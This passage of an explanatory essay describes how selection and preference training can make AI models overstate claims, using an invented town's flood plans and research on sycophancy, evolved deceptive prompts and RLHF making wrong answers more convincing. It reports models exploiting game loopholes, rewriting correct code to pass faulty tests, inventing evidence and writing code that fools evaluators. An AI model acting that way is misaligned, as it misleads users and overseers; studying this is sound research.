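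Researchers call the effect in-context reward hacking, and Pan and colleagues, among others, studied it in 2024. The model's weights stay the same throughout. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) calls the way such models adapt through their context "in-context reinforcement learning."

The same loop could start in Ashford through a seemingly harmless feature that adds every adopted plan to the prompt as an example of what the council likes. With ten drafts per meeting and one overstated draft in a thousand, there is a 63% chance that the council adopts at least one overstated plan within its first 100 meetings. If that example raises the model's rate to one overstated draft in twenty, the chance of an overstated winner at the next meeting rises to 40%, and each such winner adds another example. The n-fold limit still holds at every meeting, but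 the base rate it applies to is now much higher.

The one-in-twenty figure is invented, but recent models do show a slow start followed by persistence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on series of text games that a player could exploit, keeping the record of earlier games in the context. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played 20 series each. They often needed several games to find the exploit, but once a model had used it, it almost always did so again. Since the weights had not changed, the record of earlier games must have carried the behaviour forward. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never used the exploit in this set-up.

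Feedback can also push a model away from a good answer. In *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs and revised them after seeing a failed test, and some of the tests were deliberately wrong. One model wrote a correct program, saw that it had failed a wrong test, and rewrote it to pass. The new program failed most of the correct tests that the researchers had kept hidden. Both open and commercial models made this kind of error. The equivalent in Ashford would be a note that wrongly calls a fair plan vague, after which the model stops writing fair plans.

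Neither experiment involved winning a person's approval. A lost game or a failed test is also a much clearer signal than a council's vote, which doesn't show why a plan won. A model might need many more examples to infer what councillors like, unless the software's notes describe it.

### Notes about the chooser

Many assistants keep a profile of the user. To measure the effect of such a profile, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user made a doubtful claim, and sent them to 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared how often the models agreed when they should have objected, with and without extra material before the message.

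| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation in keeping with it | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long run of maths, science and coding questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long run of maths, science and coding questions only | −1.45 |

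The profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Somebody else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the models were responding to information about the user and not just to having a profile.

The profiles described people's lives and opinions, but not which answers they had chosen before. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to information about a chooser, but it is weaker evidence of how they use a record of which answers were chosen. The users were also synthetic, and each model wrote only one reply. A real profile that grows over months could have a larger or smaller effect.

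The profile had the strongest effect when it came immediately before the message, and a weaker one when some 32,000 tokens of other text came in between. A council's software that places its notes directly before each request would be putting them where a profile had the most effect.

### Prompts that compete

Councils and developers often reuse the same instructions across many requests, and a developer can improve them by trying variations and keeping whichever scores best. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports an example from a working system for identifying defects. One change to the prompt, which adopted the preferred vocabulary of a model acting as judge, raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

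Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran a controlled comparison of prompts aimed at persuasion and prompts aimed at truth. They used the kind of debate that Khan and colleagues had studied, about a story that the judge hasn't read. The debaters and the judge were all language models from the Qwen 2.5 family.

Reedi and colleagues began with 35 short prompts, some as blunt as "You lie", in seven families that included logic, emotional appeal and deception. A tournament gave each prompt an Elo rating, which estimates skill from wins and losses, as in chess. In each of 20 generations, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family and had a model write variations on the rest. The exception was a family of deliberately bad strategies, where they kept the lower-rated half as a check on the method. In the persuasion version,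 a prompt's rating rose when it won debates, whether or not its answer was correct. In the truth version, pairs of prompts shared a rating, which rose when the judge reached the right answer.

The prompts selected for truth often scored higher on the questions used during selection, but the prompts selected for persuasion frequently matched or beat them on new questions. The main measure was the gap between a prompt's scores on the two sets of questions. Persuasion produced the smaller gap in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions. The gaps differed most, by 13.94 percentage points, for the smallest model and three questions.

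That headline result is weak evidence. The test set in that condition also had only three questions, so each one made up a third of the score. With 100 questions, the difference for the same model was 0.59 points, and for the middle-sized model it favoured truth by 1.61 points. A small gap also doesn't imply high accuracy, since a prompt that does equally badly on old and new questions has no gap. The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that when two sides argue against each other, selecting prompts for persuasion need not make the judge less accurate.

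It also shows that such selection can favour deceptive prompts. In one run, the logic prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but the deception prompts overtook them in the last two. The evolved deception prompts told the debater to present itself as the leading authority and to stress how widely experts agreed. Prompts in several families also grew much longer, with the logic prompts going from around 10 words to over 200. Reedi and colleagues warn against using persuasion as the only aim, because it can reward deception. In Ashford nobody argues the other side, so claims of authority would face less resistance than they did in these debates.

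Systems that propose scientific ideas use a similar process. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that generates research hypotheses, has a model compare them in debates, and ranks them by Elo rating. One component writes new hypotheses based on the highest-ranked ones. Another looks for patterns in the reviews and debates and writes a critique, which the software appends to every component's prompt in the next round. The researchers describe this as learning without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. At the end, a scientist reviews the ranked list and decides what to test. *EvoSci* (2026), another such system, also compares ideas in pairs, but uses its tournament to grade them.

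Co-Scientist's ratings rose as it ran, across 203 research goals. The ratings alone don't show whether its hypotheses got better or only got better at winning debates judged by a model. Other checks give some reassurance. Rewriting the leading ideas raised precision on a set of hard science questions with known answers from 70.9% to 75.4%, and some of the proposed cancer drugs worked on cells in the laboratory. On that kind of question, the critique itself only slightly improved how well the reviews separated right answers from wrong ones, from 0.629 to 0.634 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

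Access to evidence made a larger difference. Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing component ideas that other scientists had already published, which should have scored low for novelty. The component scored them 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. A tournament that relied on reviews done without search would have favoured ideas that merely sounded new, and the critique would have carried that bias into the next round.

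### Choosing among versions of a model

A developer may produce many versions of a model, let people vote on the versions' answers, and release the version that wins. The votes determine which weights the public gets, even though they don't change any version's weights.

Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a model. Nineteen overstate the tests in one flood plan in a thousand, and the other, by some accident of training, does so in one in ten. People always prefer an overstated plan to a fair one and otherwise choose at random. The odd version will win about 55% of its comparisons with any other. In 1,000 votes, chance alone rarely moves an even contest beyond 53%, so the developer would see a clear winner and could easily mistake it for a better model.

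The 20 versions overstated about 0.6% of their plans on average, while the released one overstates 10%, so a single choice made overstated plans about 17 times as common. This is within the n-fold limit for a choice among 20 versions. Ashford's councillors now choose from ten drafts by the released model, and 65% of the time at least one of the ten is overstated. If the developer builds the next 20 versions from the released one, selection can increase overstatement further, much as breeders change a breed over generations without altering any individual animal.

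Choosing between versions this way takes many votes, so a company with millions of users can do it but a town council can't. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena collect similar votes, though usually between answers from different models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for agreement in those votes, which suggests that votes between versions would favour somewhat more agreeable ones. This evidence is indirect, because they compared individual answers and did not study how developers decide what to release.

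### What remains after the session ends

Each of these routes stores its effect in a different place, so each requires a different remedy.

| Route | What remains | What erases it | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier training on preferences | Habits in the weights | Retraining or replacing the model | Everyone who uses the model |
| Results shown during one session | Nothing, unless the software saves them | Ending the session | The chooser in that session |
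| Saved notes or a profile | Text in the software's memory | Deleting the text | The choosers whose requests include it |
| Evolved prompts and critiques | The wording of the prompt | Restoring an earlier prompt | Everyone whose requests use that prompt |
| Choice among versions | The released model's weights | Going back to another version, if the developer kept one | Everyone who uses the model |

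Wahi emphasises that people can read saved text, compare versions and restore an old one more easily than they can with weights. But reading the text doesn't reveal all its effects, since a small change in wording can have a large effect on what the model writes. An instruction to "stress proven solutions" looks like ordinary advice, and a council might not connect it with false claims about a barrier.

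Deleting text can also help show whether a model's behavior comes from saved notes or from its weights. In a fourth imagined town, Dunmore, the software uses the same model as Ashford's and has collected notes on past choices. The model now overstates the tests in one draft out of a hundred. Dunmore's discarded drafts would look like those of Brookhaven, where the developers trained the model on past choices. If an investigator runs both models without any notes, Dunmore's rate should fall back to one in a thousand, while Brookhaven's should stay the same. The investigator would have to remove everything that came from the notes, including any summaries or standing instructions the software wrote.

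The test would not detect a model that won a vote among versions. Its rate would stay high with an empty prompt, as Brookhaven's does, even though no one had trained it on people's choices. To tell whether a model was selected this way or trained on choices, an investigator would need the developer's training records or the versions that lost.

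## What changes when the choices are fed back into training?

Brookhaven's model overstates its tests in one plan out of a hundred even with an empty prompt, because its developers trained it on past choices. Developers can train on choices in several ways, which differ in what they record about each choice and how they use that record to update the weights. In each case the updated model writes the next drafts, so each round of choosing starts from the effects of the one before.

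### From a pick to a weight update

Fine-tuning on winners trains the model to imitate each chosen plan. A training program calculates how probable the model made each token of the winning plan, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The program doesn't use the losing drafts. If the councillors picked a plan that calls the barrier proven, the model becomes a little more likely to write "proven" after similar words.

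Other methods learn from the losing answer as well. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Liu and colleagues call it a one-stage method because it needs no separate reward model. DPO relies on a standard result about RLHF. Suppose developers want to maximise the average score *r* minus β times the divergence from the model they started with. The best model would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(*r*/β), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. An answer's score is therefore β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has grown, apart from a constant that is the same for every answer. DPO puts this expression into the formula that predicts which of two answers people prefer, and adjusts the weights until the model's probabilities fit the recorded choices.

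If the councillors prefer an overstated plan to a fair one two times out of three, a model trained with β = 1 fits their choices once the ratio of overstated to fair plans has doubled. With β = 0.1, the ratio has to grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. The size of the change therefore depends heavily on β, which the developers choose, even when the votes are the same.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on each answer. It compares the answer's implied score, the same one DPO uses, with the average for the model's own answers. Training then pushes liked answers above that average and disliked ones below it, with a weaker push on answers already well on the correct side. A councillor can therefore supply training data by approving or rejecting a single plan, without comparing it with another.

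Reinforcement learning against a reward model is a step further removed from the councillors' original choices. A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices can score millions of new drafts, so the councillors never see most of the answers used in training. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can move the model from its previous version. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat prompts as independent, so the score depends on one answer and not on what the council does next month.

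### Repeated rounds of picking the best

Suppose the councillors' taste never changes and the model imitates its winners exactly after each round. As before, the winner of *n* drafts lands below position *u* in the councillors' ranking with probability *u*^*n*. After one round of training, a single draft from the new model lands below *u* with that same probability, so the best of *n* new drafts does so with probability (*u*^*n*)^*n* = *u*^(*n*²). Each further round multiplies the power by *n*, so *k* rounds of best-of-*n* give the same result as a single round of best-of-*n*^*k*.

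If an answer always wins and has an original base rate of *p*, its share after *k* rounds of best-of-*n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*^*k*). When *p* is 0.1%, ten rounds of best-of-2 equal one round of best-of-1,024 and raise the share to 64%. Three rounds of best-of-16 equal one round of best-of-4,096 and raise it to 98%. Without training, councillors who choose between two drafts would adopt an overstated plan about 0.2% of the time, however many meetings they held. Each round of training can still raise the share at most *n*-fold, but these limits multiply, so *k* rounds can raise it up to *n*^*k*-fold.

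With pairs, the share roughly doubles each round while it is small, from 0.2% to 0.4%, 0.8% and then 1.6%. It reaches 3% after five rounds and 23% after eight.

Developers might see nothing wrong, because each round would look like progress when measured by the councillors' approval. According to *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), the best of *n* drafts beats a fresh draft from the original model with probability *n*/(*n* + 1) when the same scorer judges both. A model that learned to imitate exactly the better of two drafts in each round would therefore beat its original version in two thirds of comparisons after one round, and in more than 99.9% after ten.

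*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) turned this compounding into a training method. Getting the effect of a large *n* normally requires drawing that many drafts for every prompt. The method instead trains a model to imitate the better of two drafts from a slightly older copy of itself, updates the copy, and repeats. On a summarisation task, models trained against a fixed starting model with *n* of 4, 8 or 16 stopped improving, and they stopped sooner when *n* was smaller. When the copy was updated during training, the reward kept rising with *n* of only 2 or 4. Google DeepMind used a version of the method on released models, including Gemma 1.1.

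Sessa and colleagues also showed that best-of-*n* is the exact solution to an RLHF problem in which the score is roughly the logarithm of an answer's position *u* and the penalty β is 1/(*n* − 1). Choosing from more drafts is therefore equivalent to training with a weaker penalty. Because this score depends only on an answer's rank, they conjectured that it would be harder to exploit than an ordinary reward. That may be true when a reward model gives a few answers wildly inflated scores, but it wouldn't help if the councillors themselves rank overstated plans at the top.

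### A chooser who is only sometimes misled

Most councils wouldn't fall for an overstated plan every time. Let *q* be the probability that an overstated plan beats a fair one, and let *p* now stand for the current share of overstated plans. The council chooses between two drafts. Both are overstated with probability *p*², so the winner is too. One of each turns up with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the overstated one then wins with probability *q*. If the model imitates the winners, its new share is

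*p*² + 2*qp*(1 − *p*),

and subtracting *p* gives a change per round of

(2*q* − 1) *p*(1 − *p*).

The sign of the change depends only on whether *q* is above or below one half. The table starts from a share of 0.1%.

| Chance that an overstated plan beats a fair one | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 3.7% | 64% |
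| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.001% | close to zero |

At *q* = 0.6, the share of overstated drafts grows by a fifth in each early round and passes half in round 38. With selection alone, the same weakness would raise the rate of overstated winners from 0.1% to 0.12%, which nobody would notice. The early rounds of training are almost as hard to detect. After five rounds the share is 0.25%, so a developer who read a thousand drafts would expect to find two or three overstated plans instead of one.

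The same loop removes overstatement if the councillors spot it even slightly more often than they fall for it. At *q* = 0.4, a model that overstated in 10% of its plans would do so in 1.2% after ten rounds. Feedback therefore amplifies the choosers' average judgement, whether good or bad.

The average win rate, *q*, can hide large differences between groups of voters. Suppose a developer trains one model on the votes of many towns. An overstated plan beats a fair one 65% of the time in trusting towns and 30% of the time in careful towns, where an engineer sits on the council. If the two kinds of town cast equal numbers of votes, *q* is 0.475 and overstatement dies out everywhere, even in the trusting towns. If only 30% of the votes come from careful towns, *q* is 0.545 and overstatement spreads to the careful towns too.

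In the preference data that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed, the more agreeable answer won between 52% and 59% of the time, which suggests plausible values for *q*. Over ten rounds, a rare habit would become only 1.5 times as common at the lower rate and about five times as common at the higher. But an agreeable answer isn't always misleading, and it's uncertain how closely real training follows this curve. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence that RLHF strengthens sycophancy as mostly observational, and notes that this evidence often can't show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or their interaction is responsible.

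Showing an uncertain chooser more drafts speeds up the spread of overstated plans, up to a limit. If *q* is 0.6, a person is 1.5 times as likely to choose an overstated plan as a fair one. Suppose this ratio still holds when people choose among ten drafts. A rare overstated plan then becomes 1.43 times as common each round, compared with 1.2 times when people choose between two. However many drafts people see, the growth can't exceed 1.5 times per round.

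### Training on what people have picked and posted

A proposer can learn from people's choices even if nobody intends to train it on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give the example of Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures. A developer who trains a new image generator on JourneyDB is therefore training it on pictures that users chose, perhaps without knowing it.

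Ferbach and colleagues analysed what happens when this repeats. Their choosers pick among *K* candidates with probabilities proportional to e^*r*, as in the ten-draft example. They proved that, if each new model learns only from the previous model's winners, the average of e^*r* rises every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The rise stops when all the drafts please people equally. The models converge on giving only the answers people like most among those the first model could already give, in their original relative proportions.

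They also found that, with very many candidates, *t* rounds of this retraining have the same result as one run of RLHF with a penalty of β = 1/*t*. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, the setting at which a two-to-one preference became a 1,024-fold change. The retraining doesn't require a reward model or a record of which pictures lost.

In their experiments, an image model was first trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then generated 50,000 pictures per round. A classifier, standing in for human choosers, picked 2,500 of them to keep. When the classifier preferred aeroplanes, the model was drawing almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it preferred pictures it could classify confidently, whatever their class, the mix of classes still became more and more unequal, because some classes are easier to recognise. In the same way, councillors who like clearly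 written plans might end up with more barriers and fewer restored wetlands if barriers are easier to describe.

Adding real photographs to each round of training slowed this down. The classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before levelling off. Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the model can't drift beyond a fixed distance from the original data if winners make up less than 1/*K* of the training set. The n-fold limit explains this threshold, since diluting the winners by more than a factor of *K* cancels any growth from choosing among *K* candidates.

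In the flood-plan formula, the threshold can be sharp. With *q* = 0.6, a rare overstated plan becomes 1.2 times as common per round. Suppose 0.1% of the original plans are overstated. If winners make up 80% of each round's training data and original plans the other 20%, the growth factor is 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, and the share of overstated plans settles at about 0.5%. If winners make up 90%, the factor is 1.08, and the share climbs to about 45%.

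*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the earlier assumption that choosers never change, and lets people's tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without original data, the system can settle on any single kind of output. A kind with a large enough head start in both the model's output and people's taste takes over completely, which the researchers call "winner lock-in". With enough original data in each round, the system has only one possible end state, wherever it starts. The researchers' tests on small image and text models agreed with the theory.

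In Ashford this drift might help, since the councillors would read mostly fair plans and come to prefer them. It would be more dangerous in a town where overstated plans were already common. However, Wei and colleagues assume that people come to like what they see often, and councillors whose "proven" barrier leaks may instead come to dislike such claims.

Other researchers have studied choosers who differ from one another or act in bad faith. According to Wei and colleagues, *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that adding reference data keeps retraining stable even with noisy and varied choosers, and *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that well-meant choices can backfire when several models interact. Some choosers may mislead deliberately, as a barrier manufacturer might if it cast its own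 votes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested deliberately misleading choices on CIFAR-10 and found that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect the model.

### Reinforcement learning and filtering at equal strength

People often assume that reinforcement learning exploits a flawed reward model more than filtering does. Gao and colleagues tested this by applying both methods to the same small reward models. For reinforcement learning, the gain in true score was close to

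*d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* is again the square root of the divergence, and α and β are fitted constants with different values from those for best-of-n. (This β is unrelated to the penalty in RLHF.) The curve also rises to a peak and then falls, though more slowly than the best-of-n curve does.

Divergence grows much more slowly with best-of-n than with reinforcement learning. With best-of-n, a chooser would need about 1.3 billion drafts to reach a divergence of 20. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the model the last step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

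They therefore also compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, where the two looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first improved the true score less for the same reward-model score, but its true score later peaked higher. So for equal optimisation, training was no worse than filtering in these experiments. Training is riskier mainly because it can continue far past the peak without anyone having to draw a billion drafts.

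Khalaf and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the similarity. Their best-of-Poisson method, which only filters, has a divergence within about 0.007 of the ideal RLHF model's when both reach the same average score. Their result that true quality has at most one turning point also applies to that ideal model.

A penalty for drifting did not solve the problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It worked like stopping the training early and gave no better true score for a given divergence, although they warned that this might depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the problem also affects methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preference pairs, as DPO does. These methods followed the same curve as reinforcement learning, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Smaller models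 relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality.

In theory, fresh feedback helps more. If developers divide the training into *k* stages and fit a new reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the true score will be higher by β*d* log *k*. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that the distances of the stages add up, which they had not tested. New votes would correct a reward model that had misjudged the councillors. But if the councillors are wrong about the barrier, every new batch of votes will repeat their error. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their set-up leaves out is this gap between what people label as better and what they really want.

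The number of votes also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that the gain grows at most with the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The number of comparisons limits the gain because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* random answers is only slightly better than the best of *M*. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since going further risks optimising the reward model's mistakes.

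They checked this with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a large reward model. The best achievable true score closely followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, both for best-of-n and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers. By that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40%. The exact curve is still uncertain, because the plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models. They did not train a language model against the scores or use human judges.

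The same limit may not apply to learned persuasion, because the proof assumes a starting model with no information about which answers people prefer. A model trained on an enormous amount of human argument already has information about what persuades people, so a proposer might learn to persuade from far fewer votes than the formula implies.

### Where real training departs from the arithmetic

Models imitate imperfectly, and in small datasets a rare answer can vanish by chance. If Ashford fine-tuned on only 100 winning plans, and 0.2% of winners were overstated on average, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 100 was overstated. If one was, overstated plans would make up 1% of the training set, five times their expected share. The training method matters too. When Sessa and colleagues trained a model only to imitate winners, it lagged behind versions that also used a reinforcement-style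 update. This may partly explain why fine-tuning on persuasive conversations did so little in Hackenburg and colleagues' political experiment.

The formulas also treat every round as the same request, but developers train on thousands of different prompts, and each update changes weights the model uses for all of them. Praise for one "proven" barrier could make the model sound more confident about bridges and school roofs, including in towns that never voted on any. The update could also teach a broader habit than the one that won. A confident tone is much more common than a false test report, so training has more examples of it to reinforce from the start.

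Tailoring undermines the protection that careful choosers give to everyone else. In the example with equal numbers of trusting and careful towns, overstatement died out because the model wrote the same mix of plans for both. If requests reveal which kind of town is asking, for instance by mentioning an engineer, training can raise overstatement in the trusting towns by 30% per round while reducing it in the careful ones. After ten rounds it would reach 1.4% in the trusting towns and almost disappear in the others. The developer's overall approval figures would improve, and an engineer who tested the model with her own town's requests would find it more honest than before.

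Developers may also train the proposer with the later choice in mind. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods that update a model according to how good the winner of a batch is, instead of how good each draft is. If the councillors always choose an overstated plan when they see one, a model that overstates in a quarter of its drafts already gives them at least one in 94% of batches of ten. Overstating more often would raise that figure only slightly, so training would do little to encourage it. An investigator who read the discarded drafts would find most of them fair.

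Exact imitation can only make existing answers more or less common, so in Ferbach and colleagues' theory an answer that the first model could never give stays impossible. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so the practical limit is how rare an answer can be and still turn up. If an argument appears once in a billion drafts and always wins, selection alone would need about a billion drafts to make it likely. Thirty rounds of best-of-2 with exact imitation would have the same effect, but only if the training drafts included the argument at least once, and a few million drafts probably wouldn't. Real training can get around this limit because an update that makes one fairly persuasive plan more likely also raises the probability of similar plans, including some the original model would almost never have written, and the next round can select among those.

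## When have models actually learned to win approval by misleading people?

Brookhaven is an invented town, and the formulas for its model assume exact imitation and unchanging tastes. Researchers have also trained real models on approval and checked whether their answers became more misleading. In the best-known experiments, the approval came from reward models, simulated users or simulated audiences. Researchers reported more misleading answers after training in all of these experiments, but the effects range from large to barely detectable, and critics have traced part of one result to the training setup.

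### Convincing evaluators without getting more answers right

Researchers studying misleading models had mostly built them on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive people or by training it on deliberately flawed rewards. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF would produce such a model by accident. Wen, Zhong and colleagues chose tasks with known right answers to compare how often a model was right with how often people believed it.

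One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The other task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 official tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Wen and colleagues started with two fairly small models, Llama 2 7B for the questions and Deepseek-Coder 7B for the programs, fine-tuned both on good examples, and then trained them with PPO.

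The reward came from stand-ins for human judgment. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages, which Khan and colleagues had collected for their work on debate, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. In a pilot study, they had noticed that people checking a program usually wrote only two or three simple tests. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated less well with people's verdicts (0.49).

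The researchers then hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, a freelancing site, to judge the answers. The evaluators had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, though most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and weren't told whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

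| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on this task | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

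Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were. After training with the first reward model, the evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

The evaluators tried as hard with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes per question in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The effect was also widespread rather than limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

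The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the wrong arguments were consistent, and one included economic statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Programs written after RLHF had fewer clearly separated parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the program written before. But it passed every test the evaluator thought of, while the earlier program failed the first one.

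As a control, the researchers trained the same models on actual correctness. The models gave more correct answers, approval rose only a little or even fell, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training on the stand-in rewards. On the questions, evaluators often chose "I'm not sure", because this training rewarded the right choice but did nothing to improve the argument. So the misleading answers seem to have come from the stand-in rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

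The researchers also tried a detector, developed by others, that reads a model's internal activity. The original version was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to sabotage its code, but an improved version did little better than guessing on the models from this experiment. If that holds more widely, researchers can't test their detectors only on models that someone has built to deceive. It also makes it more important to know whether these models really had learned to mislead by accident.

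### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), an article for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll argued that the original study's set-up had pushed the models towards this result. They accepted that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, which Carroll had helped demonstrate by co-leading an experiment with simulated users. But they doubted that the original study showed how often standard RLHF actually teaches models to mislead.

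Researchers who meant to build on the experiment first re-ran it with the published code. The trained model's reward rose and its accuracy fell slightly, as in the original. But the model gave the same letter in about 98% of cases, A in some runs and B in others. Before RLHF, the original model already answered B 88.5% of the time.

The reason was that the code cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, although Llama 2 can take in about 4,000. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough to settle the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them did not. GPT-4o was a reasonable judge because it could answer more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full stories. A model that got every remaining question right and guessed the others would reach an accuracy of only 56% or 57%, so correctness could hardly have risen much, whatever the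 reward.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so they could score an argument only by how it sounded. Since the proposer usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward models couldn't check it, training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

According to the critics, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, because human evaluators also work with limited information. The first author pointed out that the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates couldn't read the whole story either. The critics replied that those judges had other help, including quotations that the system had checked against the story. They also complained that Wen and colleagues mention none of this in the paper. That complaint is a little unfair, because an appendix lists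 what the reward models received, and the story isn't on the list, though few readers would have noticed. The cuts are harder to defend than the reward model's limits.

To test their explanation, the critics repaired one of the three settings, question answering with a general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read a whole story, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%. (A training curve in the article's appendix runs from 36% to 70%, so the starting point is less certain than the end.) In the new prompts, they also asked the reward model to judge whether the answer was right and marked which quotations came from the story. These changes make the score much harder to game, so the run shows what happens when the reward model has the evidence.

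In a further run, the critics kept Llama 3.1 and their other changes, but cut the stories short again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as they expected, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not come back. In their summary, they attribute that pattern entirely to the missing stories, but this run suggests that something else contributed, perhaps the older model or the lack of reasoning before the answer. They did not separate these causes. Computing time was scarce, and each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days.

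The critics' test for reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, but in the finding they were checking, people approved of more answers while accuracy stayed about the same. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still be getting better at defending wrong answers. Only human evaluators could reveal that, and the critics used none.

The critics examined the programming task only briefly. Between 30% and 35% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit, and the code cut them off. The same limit applied to the model's programs, which may have encouraged dense code that evaluators found hard to read. But most of the descriptions fit, and the reward still went to any program that passed the two easiest tests. The criticism therefore applies less to the programming result, though the size of that result is uncertain.

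The original evaluators were real people who had the passages, and they accepted more wrong answers after training. That finding supports the conclusion that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing when the model can't find the right answer and its scorer can't check, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title. Missing stories would be a bug in a normal training pipeline, but for some real questions, such as how long Ashford's barrier will last, the missing information is unavoidable.

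### A booking assistant that hides its failures

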